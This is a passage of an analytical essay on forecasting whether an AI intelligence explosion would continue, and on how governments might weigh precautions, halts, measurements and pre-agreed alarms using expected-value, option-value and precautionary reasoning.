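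Evidence can be surprising and still barely help us decide whether an intelligence explosion would continue or stall. After METR's report on Anthropic, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed their predictions sharply. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to acceleration like that in the report, and that Eli Lifland's median date for an AI system able to take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. These are reasonable changes to a forecast of when AI could do the research. But if an observation had a 5% chance on one view of what happens next and a 4% chance on the other, its likelihood ratio is only 1.25, so it favors the first view only slightly.

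In a small study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, how they would react to hypothetical evidence. The participants estimated the probability that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The study measured progress by how much more compute the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer models.

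| Group | Median probability | If AI beats people at month-long research projects |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

The superforecasters' change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, and the specialists' to barely more than 1. Both groups thought they would learn little from better-than-human scores on a benchmark of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027. The samples are tiny, and a median can hide large changes by individuals. A threefold acceleration could also come from a single jump, so these figures are weak evidence about whether growth would keep speeding up.

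### What AI researchers say

Researchers might know things that aren't in the published data. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The 14 core questions covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks and rules might follow. One asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion and which parts of the idea they doubted.

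Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the 25 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good research ideas, and often expected the latter to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could generate ideas easily enough but would have difficulty telling good ones from bad.

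The experts' answers are easy to overstate, because someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is possible can also think it unlikely. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the 25 experts said automation could lead to an explosion, but didn't mention the 16 interviews that included doubts.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail firsthand. They may well have better information, but some participants noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Academics face pressures too. One said that raising the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and others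 described a culture that rewards criticism. The split is therefore weak evidence for either side.

Field and colleagues acknowledge that the sample wasn't random and that one person developed the categories for the analysis. They used Claude, an AI model, to sort participants' positions for their charts. Participants heard a definition that described the result of an explosion as exponential growth, which strictly means a constant growth rate, so their answers don't show how many expected the growth rate to keep rising. The core questions also didn't ask for probabilities.

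In a larger survey from 2023, AI Impacts described an argument that once AI does nearly all research, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Of 299 respondents, 9% chose "quite likely", defined as a probability of at least 81%, and another 20% chose "likely". The answers predate AI systems that write most of their developers' code, so they are now mainly useful as history.

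### The case for experiments

Experiments could provide better evidence than opinion. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose estimates of *r* appear above, argue that theory and statistics have yielded most of what they can from the existing data. Staff, chips and training data all grew together historically, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the progress. An experiment can change one while holding the others fixed.

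Besides the tests of compute described earlier, Ho and Whitfill want to know how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new datasets, and compare all four combinations. If most of the gain came from the data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

One critic of the proposal doubts that such experiments would reveal much that machine-learning research hasn't already covered, and would rather study the tasks that AI would have to take over and whether it is gaining the skills it lacks for them, such as learning from few examples or learning on the job. That would help show when AI could do the research. It wouldn't show whether the additional research would produce enough progress to sustain the loop, so it can't replace the experiments.

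Ho and Whitfill concede that experiments won't settle everything, partly because researchers would still need a model to interpret the results. The estimates may also be too imprecise. In the chess study, the standard error of *r* was 0.15. If the true value for AI research were 1.07, the central efficiency estimate given earlier, the standard error would have to shrink to about 0.035 to put *r* two standard errors above 1, which would take about 18 times as much data of the same quality. If the true value were 2 or 0.5, a study as precise as the chess one would be enough to show whether *r* was above or below 1.

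Modest experiments are therefore worth running, because they could rule out extreme values of *r*. They are unlikely to settle the question if *r* is near the threshold, and Ord's result implies that they would measure returns at today's level of capability, not at the levels an explosion would reach.

### A range of credence

If AI can do all AI research, the stock of chips is fixed and nobody deliberately slows the work, the growth rate might keep rising for at least several rounds. Given the evidence, any credence in this from roughly 15% to 60% is defensible. This range is a judgement, not a model's output. Its upper end matches the top of Eth and Davidson's estimate. The share of simulation runs that produced an explosion, 49%, also falls within the range, although that figure is not a probability. Doubts about compute for experiments, and the likelihood that past data make *r* look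 too high, are good reasons for a lower credence. A credence far below 15% is hard to justify while several estimates of *r* exceed 1 and nobody has shown that any bottleneck would stop the acceleration.

No one has enough evidence to be extremely confident either way. Moving from 50% to 95% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 19, and moving down to 5% takes the same ratio in the other direction. That requires at least five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely on one view as on the other. Most of the published estimates use the same growth equation and overlapping data, so four studies that agree are much weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

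Doubt about a model should also make forecasts based on it less extreme. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure of a model that puts the chance of continued acceleration at 1%, and thinks the chance is 50% if the model is wrong. The sceptic's overall credence should be about 6%. The same arithmetic should lower the credence of believers who rely on a single model that makes continued acceleration nearly certain.

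People can reasonably be nearly certain of some narrower claims, such as that capability won't become infinite through an endless series of ever shorter rounds. Confidence should also be lower the more rounds of acceleration a claim involves. Someone who gives a 40% chance to several rounds should give a lower chance to twenty.

People at opposite ends of the range could still learn a lot from the same test. If the invented probabilities above are about right, someone at 15% should move to about 51% if the growth rate rises for three rounds on fixed compute, and someone at 60% should drop to 40% if it doesn't.

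## Do the unequal stakes justify planning for a runaway process?

If any credence from 15% to 60% is defensible, a government can reasonably think an intelligence explosion would probably stall. It may still want to prepare for one that continues, because needless preparation usually does less harm than being caught unprepared. People often express this as "plan as if it will happen", which can mean three things.

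Taken literally, planning for a runaway process means believing that the explosion will continue. This is an error, because how bad an event would be doesn't affect how likely it is. People insure their houses without expecting a fire. A government that treated a 30% chance of a continued explosion as a certainty would neglect the 70% of cases in which progress stalls and overspend on precautions that help only in the other 30%.

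The advice can also mean keeping the credence that the evidence supports and multiplying it by the stakes. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and it can justify expensive preparation for something improbable.

The argument from unequal stakes can also be advice about where to direct effort. Someone who thinks a stall is more likely might still do more good by preparing for a runaway process, if one person's work would make the most difference there.

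### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the explosion continues for long enough to do serious harm. This includes a large burst that later ends. Let *L* be the size of the loss, and let *d* be the amount by which a precaution lowers the chance of that loss if the explosion does continue. The precaution costs *C* whatever happens. Its expected benefit is *p* × *d* × *L*, so it is worth its cost when

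$$p > \frac{C}{d \times L}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The table applies it to two precautions against a loss of 1,000.

| | Cheap precaution | Halt to development |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 200 |
| Reduction in the chance of the loss | 2 points | 50 points |
| Break-even probability | 5% | 40% |
| Expected net gain at a credence of 15% | 2 | −125 |
| At 30% | 5 | −50 |
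| At 60% | 11 | 100 |

People at opposite ends of the defensible range of credences should agree on the cheap precaution, even without further research on the returns to AI research. They can still reasonably disagree about the halt, because its 40% threshold falls within that range. So even if the stakes are enormous, not every precaution is necessarily worthwhile.

Disagreement about *d* can matter as much as disagreement about *p*. If the halt reduced the chance of the loss by 80 percentage points, it would be worthwhile if *p* were above 25%. If it reduced the chance by only 30 points, *p* would have to be above 67%, which is outside the defensible range.

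The formula also leaves out the benefits that many precautions would have even if progress stalled. Noah Smith, in his preface to Naam's essay, expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects with or without an explosion. Forethought suggests several preparations that would be useful even without one, such as building AI tools that help groups make decisions and removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using AI. If the cheap precaution also saved 0.5 when progress stalled, its break-even probability would fall from 5% to about 2.6%.

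### How large a budget this could justify

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to national budgets. If *s* is the share of income a country spends on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction, the best level of spending satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of remaining life}$$

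Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum. He assumes a 1% risk and values an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption, based on the figure of about $10 million that US agencies use. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8% of GDP.

His full model gives much larger numbers. Under its main assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, and with half the risk it is 8.3%. Neither figure includes any value for future generations.

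Under its main assumptions, the model also implies that the first dollar of spending is worthwhile if the extinction risk is above about 0.24%. Suppose that all of this risk comes from an explosion that continues. Someone who thinks such an explosion has a 15% chance of happening would then support some spending if it had more than a 1.6% chance of causing extinction.

These results depend heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Jones assumes that half of the risk is avoidable and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. If that spending removed only 5% of the avoidable part, the break-even risk would rise to about 3.2%, and with a 1% risk the best budget would be zero.

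### Working where effort counts most

In 2015, most people who worried about advanced AI thought it was decades away. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that they might still be doing too little to prepare in case it arrived early. If AI came late, many other people would have time to work on making it safe, but if it came soon, only those already working on the problem could help.

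He calculates the value of a little more work on a problem as the probability of facing the problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he expects the chance of success to rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Each extra unit of work then raises that chance in inverse proportion to the total, so a year of research adds ten times as much after 100 years of work as after 1,000.

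To compare AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in the following 50, he collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were that:

- early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival
- present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival
- the problem would receive 10 times as much work in total if AI arrived late

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so additional work on early arrival was about three times as valuable even though early arrival was much less likely.

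A second model reverses the result. If work done now attracts more people to the same problem, and the field keeps growing exponentially, late arrival no longer has the disadvantage of a crowded field. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that late arrival had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, and so favours late arrival. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. The individual estimates also varied so much that, in the first model, combining all the lowest ones gives 0.12 and combining all the highest gives 153.

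The argument also applies to intelligence explosions, because a runaway process would leave less time for safety work than a stall. Suppose someone thinks a runaway process has a 30% chance of happening and expects safety research to receive ten times as much work if progress stalls. If their own work would be equally relevant in both cases, and success would matter equally, preparing for the runaway process is about 4.3 times as valuable as preparing for a stall. It would be the better choice as long as they put the chance of a runaway process above about 9%.

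A whole field shouldn't prepare for only one case, though, because the returns diminish. Suppose the field has 100 years of researchers' time to allocate now and will receive another 100 only if progress stalls. With the same credence of 30% and the same logarithmic returns, it should spend 60 of its current years on the runaway process and 40 on the stall. The runaway process then gets twice the share it would get if the field divided its time by credence alone.

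This reasoning favours the cases where work would make a difference, which are not always the most dangerous ones. If a runaway process would be over before a ten-year research programme produced results, the programme should plan for a stall. People may also avoid work that will probably look pointless later. Cotton-Barratt says this may be one reason early arrival was neglected, but he also warns that the field could lose credibility if its researchers sound certain of early arrival and it doesn't happen.

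### The cost of waiting

A halt would postpone whatever good advanced AI might do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligent system might cure. He compares developing such a system to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because their risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

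But that model compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is often several years:

| Risk at the start | Safety research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
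| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

The table probably makes delay look worse than it is. Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the people alive. With a death rate of 0.8%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year would be roughly a decade instead of eight months.

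The model also counts only people alive now. Bostrom chose this perspective and left future generations for later work. He notes that if they count too, even very long delays can be justified when they lower the risk of extinction. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, though he offers a slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks a pause would be most useful once developers have a system ready to deploy, since they could then study the system itself, but a fast explosion would leave little time for that.

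In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. The answer depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. People should accept large risks if each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount to well-being, but only small ones if well-being approaches a ceiling, as it does in many economic models.

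| How well-being rises with consumption | 10% annual growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| By almost the same amount per doubling | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Towards a ceiling | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Towards a ceiling, more quickly | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% |

The two lower rows suggest that a never-ending explosion would be worth only slightly more than ordinary rapid growth. Longer lives make a much larger difference, because the gain is of the same kind as the loss from extinction. The main harm from a halt would therefore be delayed medical progress, and AI might provide some of that progress without an explosion.

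A company may also accept a different level of risk than is best for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should.

*C* should include all these forgone benefits. If *C* for the halt were 300 instead of 200, the halt's break-even probability would rise from 40% to 60%. A precaution that doesn't slow development would be as attractive as before, so the forgone benefits count against halts but not against preparation in general.

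### Precautions that backfire

A precaution can also increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Bostrom lists many ways a pause might do this. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It could drive research underground or into military programmes, or create an enforcement system that later supports authoritarian rule. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress more explosive when development resumes.

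These possibilities reduce *d*. Suppose a halt lowers the chance of the loss by 50 percentage points if it works, but has a 25% chance of backfiring and raising that chance by 30 points. On average, the halt lowers the chance of the loss by 30 points, and its break-even probability rises from 40% to 67%. If the halt had a 63% chance of backfiring, no credence would justify it.

Even a low-cost precaution can fail this test. If the precaution that costs 1 were as likely to raise the risk by 2 points as to lower it by 2, it would not reduce the risk on average and so would not be worth its cost. Anyone proposing a precaution should therefore explain why it is more likely to help than to harm, even when its cost is low.

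The type of pause also matters. Bostrom considers it relatively safe for a leading company to use some of its lead for more safety work, because this requires no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But this isn't possible when the leading companies are only weeks apart. A government moratorium could last longer, but he thinks it would be more likely to outlast its purpose.

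### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky introduced and Bostrom later developed, illustrates a well-known problem with expected-value reasoning. A stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward in return. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small the chance that the stranger is honest, a large enough promised reward gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a vast gain can always outweigh a certain, moderate one.

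Fanaticism is hard to avoid. It seems reasonable to give up a guaranteed good for a 99% chance of something ten times as good, and then to make the same kind of trade again. After a thousand trades, the chance of getting anything has fallen to about 0.004%, while the possible prize is 10^1000 times as good as the original. If every trade was an improvement, the final gamble must be better than the original guaranteed good. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have examined arguments of this form, and Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism, arguing that rejecting it has even stranger consequences.

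One way to avoid fanatical reasoning is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But any threshold seems arbitrary, and someone could justify ignoring a serious risk by dividing it into many small ones. Another way is to put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, but then additional lives or happiness would eventually count for almost nothing. Without an upper limit on well-being, the best choice in Jones's model is to accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Fanatical reasoning can therefore support reckless development as easily as extreme caution.

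The case for the cheap precaution doesn't depend on any of this. At a credence of 15%, the precaution has a 0.3% chance of preventing the loss, which is small but comparable to risks that people routinely insure against. The stakes in the example are also moderate, since the loss is only five times the cost of the halt. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. They object to basing policy on the value of the far future because doing so would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

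The effect of one person's action may still be tiny. Suppose 10,000 people contribute equally to the programme that reduces the risk by 2 points. With a credence of 30%, one person's share prevents the loss with a probability of about 0.6 in a million. This resembles Pascal's position, but here the small contributions add up to an effect that is worth its total cost, and if everyone dismissed their own share as negligible, the programme wouldn't happen.

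That answer works only if there is reason to think the combined effort achieves something. A donor who can't explain how a project would reduce the risk, and justifies it only by the trillions of people who might one day live, is in much the same position as Pascal.

### Rules that don't use probabilities

Some people would reject the calculations above because nobody can justify a value for *p*. Several decision rules don't need one. To compare them, suppose that if nobody prepares, an explosion that continues has a 60% chance of causing the loss of 1,000. The table gives the average loss under each option, including the cost of the precaution.

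| Option | Explosion continues | Explosion stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 600 | 0 |
| Cheap precaution | 581 | 1 |
| Halt | 300 | 200 |

Someone who maximizes expected value should do nothing if *p* is below 5%, take the cheap precaution between 5% and about 41%, and choose the halt above that.

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. That is the halt, whose worst loss is 300, compared with 581 and 600 for the other options. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option for the same outcome. The halt's maximum regret is 200, because it does 200 worse than doing nothing if the explosion stalls. The cheap precaution does 281 worse than the halt if the explosion continues, so this rule also favors the halt.

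Neither rule mentions probability, but each has an implicit one. This becomes clear if we ask how much each would pay for the same halt:

| Rule | Highest cost at which it chooses the halt |
|---|---|
| Expected value with a credence of 15% | 73 |
| Expected value with a credence of 60% | 289 |
| Minimax regret | about 240 |
| Maximin | 481 |

Minimax regret leads to almost the same choice as a 50% credence that the explosion will continue. Maximin leads to the same choice as certainty that it will continue, because continuation is the worse case for every option in this table. Using maximin therefore repeats the error of treating a possible runaway process as a fact, even though the rule is supposed to require no assumption about how likely one is.

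The maximin choice also depends on whether the table lists averages or final results. With final results, the worst result would be 1,000 for doing nothing, 1,001 for the cheap precaution and 1,200 for the halt, because neither precaution rules out the catastrophe. Doing nothing would then be the maximin choice.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to situations in which it is more plausible. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains that Gardiner's precautionary principle takes three conditions from John Rawls:

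- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
- The decision-maker cares little about what could be gained by taking the risk.
- The risky options have outcomes that are almost impossible to accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Hopster describes similar requirements by other philosophers, including an "anti-paranoia requirement". A runaway process is realistic enough to qualify because several measurements are consistent with one and its mechanism is well understood.

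Gardiner's principle requires action when all of these conditions hold. They plausibly hold for the cheap precaution, because a society would barely notice its cost. The halt is harder to justify, because it would delay cures and wealth that many people care a great deal about. Even the condition about probabilities holds only partly, since a credence between 15% and 60% is vague but far from complete ignorance.

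In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) raise a related objection to precautionary arguments about the climate. They argue that a precautionary principle gives clear guidance when avoiding the catastrophe is cheap and safe, but that measures against climate change are costly, carry serious risks of their own and require many governments to act. A worldwide halt to AI development would have the same problems.

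Sunstein has long criticized broader versions of the precautionary principle. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that a principle forbidding all risky steps also forbids doing nothing, because inaction has risks too. His later work is more favourable to maximin when probabilities are unavailable and the worst case is catastrophic. But he warns against it when removing the worst case would be very costly, prevent large benefits or create uncertain new risks, and a halt might do all three.

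When the uncertainty has limits, Sunstein recommends a break-even analysis that compares a measure's cost with the range of its possible benefits. For credences from 15% to 60%, the cheap precaution has an expected benefit of 3 to 12 and costs 1, so it is worthwhile throughout the range. The halt has an expected benefit of 75 to 300 and costs 200. To justify or reject it, a government would need a narrower range of credences, a better estimate of how well the halt would work, or a cheaper way to stop.

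## Planning while the question stays open

A government can usually decide in stages, rather than halting development once and for good as we have assumed so far. It can pay for a measurement before it acts, stop development for three months and look again, or pass a law that takes effect only if progress speeds up. Each of these keeps a choice open until the government knows more, and economists call the value of doing this option value.

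### The price of an open choice

The idea comes from conservation. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop wild land if nobody yet knows what the land is worth in its natural state. An owner who develops it can't change course later, but an owner who leaves it alone can. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest form of the result:

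$$\text{option value} = E[\max(B_{\text{keep}},\, B_{\text{develop}})] - \max(E[B_{\text{keep}}],\, E[B_{\text{develop}}])$$

*B* is the future benefit of each use, and *E* is the average over everything the owner might learn. The first term is the average result of waiting, learning and then picking the better use. The second is the result of picking now, using only the averages. The difference can't be negative, because the owner can always ignore what they learn.

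Here is a version of the forest example in OECD's *Quasi-option value*. A forest left standing is worth 320 if it proves rich in useful species and 60 if it doesn't, with even odds. Clearing it now is worth 200, and clearing it later is worth 140. Preserving it for ever is worth 190 on average, so clearing it now looks better if those are the only two choices. But an owner who waits to find out can keep a rich forest and clear a poor one, which is worth 230 on average. That is 30 more than clearing now. This difference is the option value, and it makes waiting the better choice. If clearing now were worth 250, it would be better than waiting, and Arrow and Fisher never argued that every irreversible step is wrong.

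Continuing AI development and halting it can both lead to mistakes that are hard to undo. If AI systems came to run their own development, people might not be able to take back control. A halt is harder to reverse than it looks, because the deaths of people waiting for a cure are permanent and the system that enforces the halt may outlast its purpose. The OECD describes a similar conflict over climate policy, where acting early commits money that can't be recovered and waiting allows irreversible warming. Option value therefore favours steps that are easy to reverse, such as a three-month pause that ends unless someone renews it, rather than always favouring a halt or delay.

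The case for waiting also depends on how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that it applies when information arrives without development. Biologists, for example, can study a forest's plants without clearing it. But an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is any oil, which strengthens the case for some drilling. How much drilling is justified depends on how quickly the information comes, since one exploratory well may be enough to answer the question.

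AI research involves both kinds of learning. Companies can measure today's returns to research without building anything more capable, but the returns at higher levels of capability will stay unknown until someone reaches those levels. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a similar point about safety. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous systems. This argument favors small steps with a long period of study after each one, but it also gives companies a convenient reason to always take another step.

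### The case for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, turn this reasoning into a model of how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as AI. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

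$$N - O > h\,s\left[\frac{O}{i-g_O} + \frac{(D-1)\,N}{i-g_N}\right]$$

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and these outputs grow at rates *g*_N and *g*_O. *h* is the current yearly chance of a disaster, and *s* is the chance that the sector can't switch back afterwards. *D* is the yearly damage as a multiple of *N*, and *i* is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left-hand side is this year's gain from switching. The brackets contain everything a trapped sector would lose from then on.

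In their example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. Half of the sectors that had switched to it would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows at 2% a year. If the new one grows at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, by which time the chance that a disaster is still coming has fallen to about 3%. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years, and the chance has fallen to about 1%.

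When a better technology makes growth faster, the first sectors should adopt it sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the last and most dangerous ones should wait longer. They should wait because the potential damage grows along with the technology, and a few years' delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output should instead adopt sooner.

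Several assumptions make the model a poor guide to the timing of an intelligence explosion:

- The new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. In an intelligence explosion, using AI for research is what makes it improve.
- Society learns about the danger equally fast at any level of adoption, so waiting costs nothing in knowledge.
- Growth stays below the discount rate. An explosion that continued would break this condition, and the equation would stop making sense.

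The 40- and 60-year figures therefore don't apply here, but one of the policy conclusions might. Companies bear only part of the damage they could cause, so they adopt the technology too early, and sometimes the most harmful sectors adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by temporarily barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology while letting the others use it. If AI research is the most dangerous use of AI, a rule could restrict that use without delaying AI in hospitals or schools.

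### What a measurement would be worth

The halt from the previous section costs 200 and is worthwhile if a government's credence in an explosion is above 40%. A government at 50% should therefore choose it, for an expected gain of 50. Now suppose the government could first measure how fast AI software is becoming more efficient, and that the result would move its credence to either 0% or 85%. These figures come from the simulation described earlier, in which an explosion occurred in none of the slowest fifth of runs and 85% of the fastest fifth.

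The higher result must have a 59% chance of coming up for the two results to average 50%. If it comes up, the halt has an expected gain of 225. If the other comes up, the government does nothing and avoids wasting 200 on a halt. On average the government gains 132 instead of 50, so the measurement is worth 82, or about two-fifths of the cost of the halt.

| Credence before the measurement | Best choice without it | Value of the measurement |
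|---|---|---|
| 15% | No halt | 40 |
| 30% | No halt | 79 |
| 40% | Either | 106 |
| 50% | Halt | 82 |
| 60% | Halt | 59 |

The measurement is worth most to a government that is undecided about the halt, but it has substantial value across the whole defensible range, so people who disagree about the halt should still agree to pay for it. A real measurement would be worth less than the table shows, because many results would fall between the two extremes and leave the government nearly as unsure as before.

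### When the answer comes too late

These values assume that the government can still stop the explosion once it has the result. But some explosions that continue may be past stopping by the time the government has measured, decided and acted. Each ten percentage points added to their share of continuing explosions lowers the value of measuring first by 25. The government could also pause while it measures, which takes 20 off the full 200 in the table.

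| Plan, at a credence of 50% | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Halt now, without measuring | 50 |
| Measure first, and the answer always comes in time | 132 |
| Measure first, but a fifth of continuing explosions outrun the answer | 82 |
| Measure first, but half of them outrun it | 7 |
| Pause while measuring, then halt or resume | 124 |
| The same, but half of the unneeded pauses become full halts | 87 |

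Halting at once is better than measuring without a pause if more than about a third of continuing explosions would go too far before the measurement produced an answer. Pausing while measuring is better than either if people can be trusted to lift the pause. When time is plentiful, its average loss is only 8 higher than that of measuring without a pause, and it protects against getting the answer too late. It loses much of this advantage if pauses tend to become permanent.

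The most informative test would take up most of the available time in the case where the government most needs to act. With *r* at 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, watching three doublings on a fixed stock of chips takes more than 26 months. The equation reaches infinity about 14 months later, and a legislature could spend that long on one bill. At *r* = 0.5 the same test would take seven years, but the government would lose nothing by waiting for it.

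Decisions also get worse under time pressure. Forethought imagines the events of the last century happening ten times as fast, which would shorten the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

### Alarms agreed in advance

A government can save time by deciding in advance how it will respond to particular events. Anthropic points out that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

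**Generation time**, the length of one full round of the loop, is the easiest to observe from outside. According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, new models appeared every six to nine months until companies learned to train models to reason, and every three to four months after that. The essay's cautious forecast is that automated research could shorten this to one or two months. But release dates track generation time only roughly, because a company can release small updates more often or keep a finished model to itself. The earlier drop to three or four months also happened without an intelligence explosion.

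**The automated share of research** measures the mechanism more directly. Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Reporting the share that still needs people would be more useful. If tasks can't replace each other, halving that share doubles the maximum speed of research, so going from 98% automated to 99% matters as much as going from 26% to 63%. An alarm set at 90% automation could therefore give very little warning.

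The growth rate at fixed compute is the best test of whether the loop can sustain itself. But no company holds its compute constant, so a regulator would have to ask for a separate experiment like the one described earlier.

Today outsiders get this information only when companies choose to release it. RAND found no systematic reporting of the share of research that is automated, the compute given to experiments run by AI, or how much of each model's improvement comes from ideas that AI produced (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, 2026). Some governments have passed transparency laws for advanced AI, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that these don't focus on automated research. Companies have reasons to define the signals in ways that suit them, so someone else should check them. Amodei proposes evaluators who work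 inside each company with the same access as an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.

At least one company already has its own alarm. Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, and *Iron Makes Iron* reports that the company told investors before going public that it might soon meet that definition. A company that judges whether its own alarm has gone off has a financial reason to conclude that it hasn't, because the alarm would require it to slow down.

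Any alarm will sometimes go off for nothing and sometimes too late. Suppose a sensitive alarm goes off after one round of rising growth, and a strict one after three. A false alarm causes a loss of 200 if it leads to a full halt, or 20 if it leads only to a short pause. A missed or late alarm causes a loss of 300, the net benefit of a halt when the explosion does continue. The probabilities are invented, though those for the strict alarm match the earlier example of a test on fixed compute.

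| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going off in time if the explosion continues | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of going off if it stalls | 40% | 10% |
| Average cost of errors if false alarms cause a full halt, at a credence of 15% | 73 | 35 |
| The same, at a credence of 50% | 55 | 70 |
| Average cost of errors if false alarms cause a short pause, at a credence of 15% | 11 | 20 |
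| The same, at a credence of 50% | 19 | 61 |

People with different credences want different alarms if an alarm triggers a full halt, but the sensitive alarm is better for both groups if it triggers only a short pause. They can therefore probably agree more easily on a sensitive alarm with a mild first response than on the exact point at which to stop everything. The table leaves out the risk that people will stop responding to alarms after frequent false ones.

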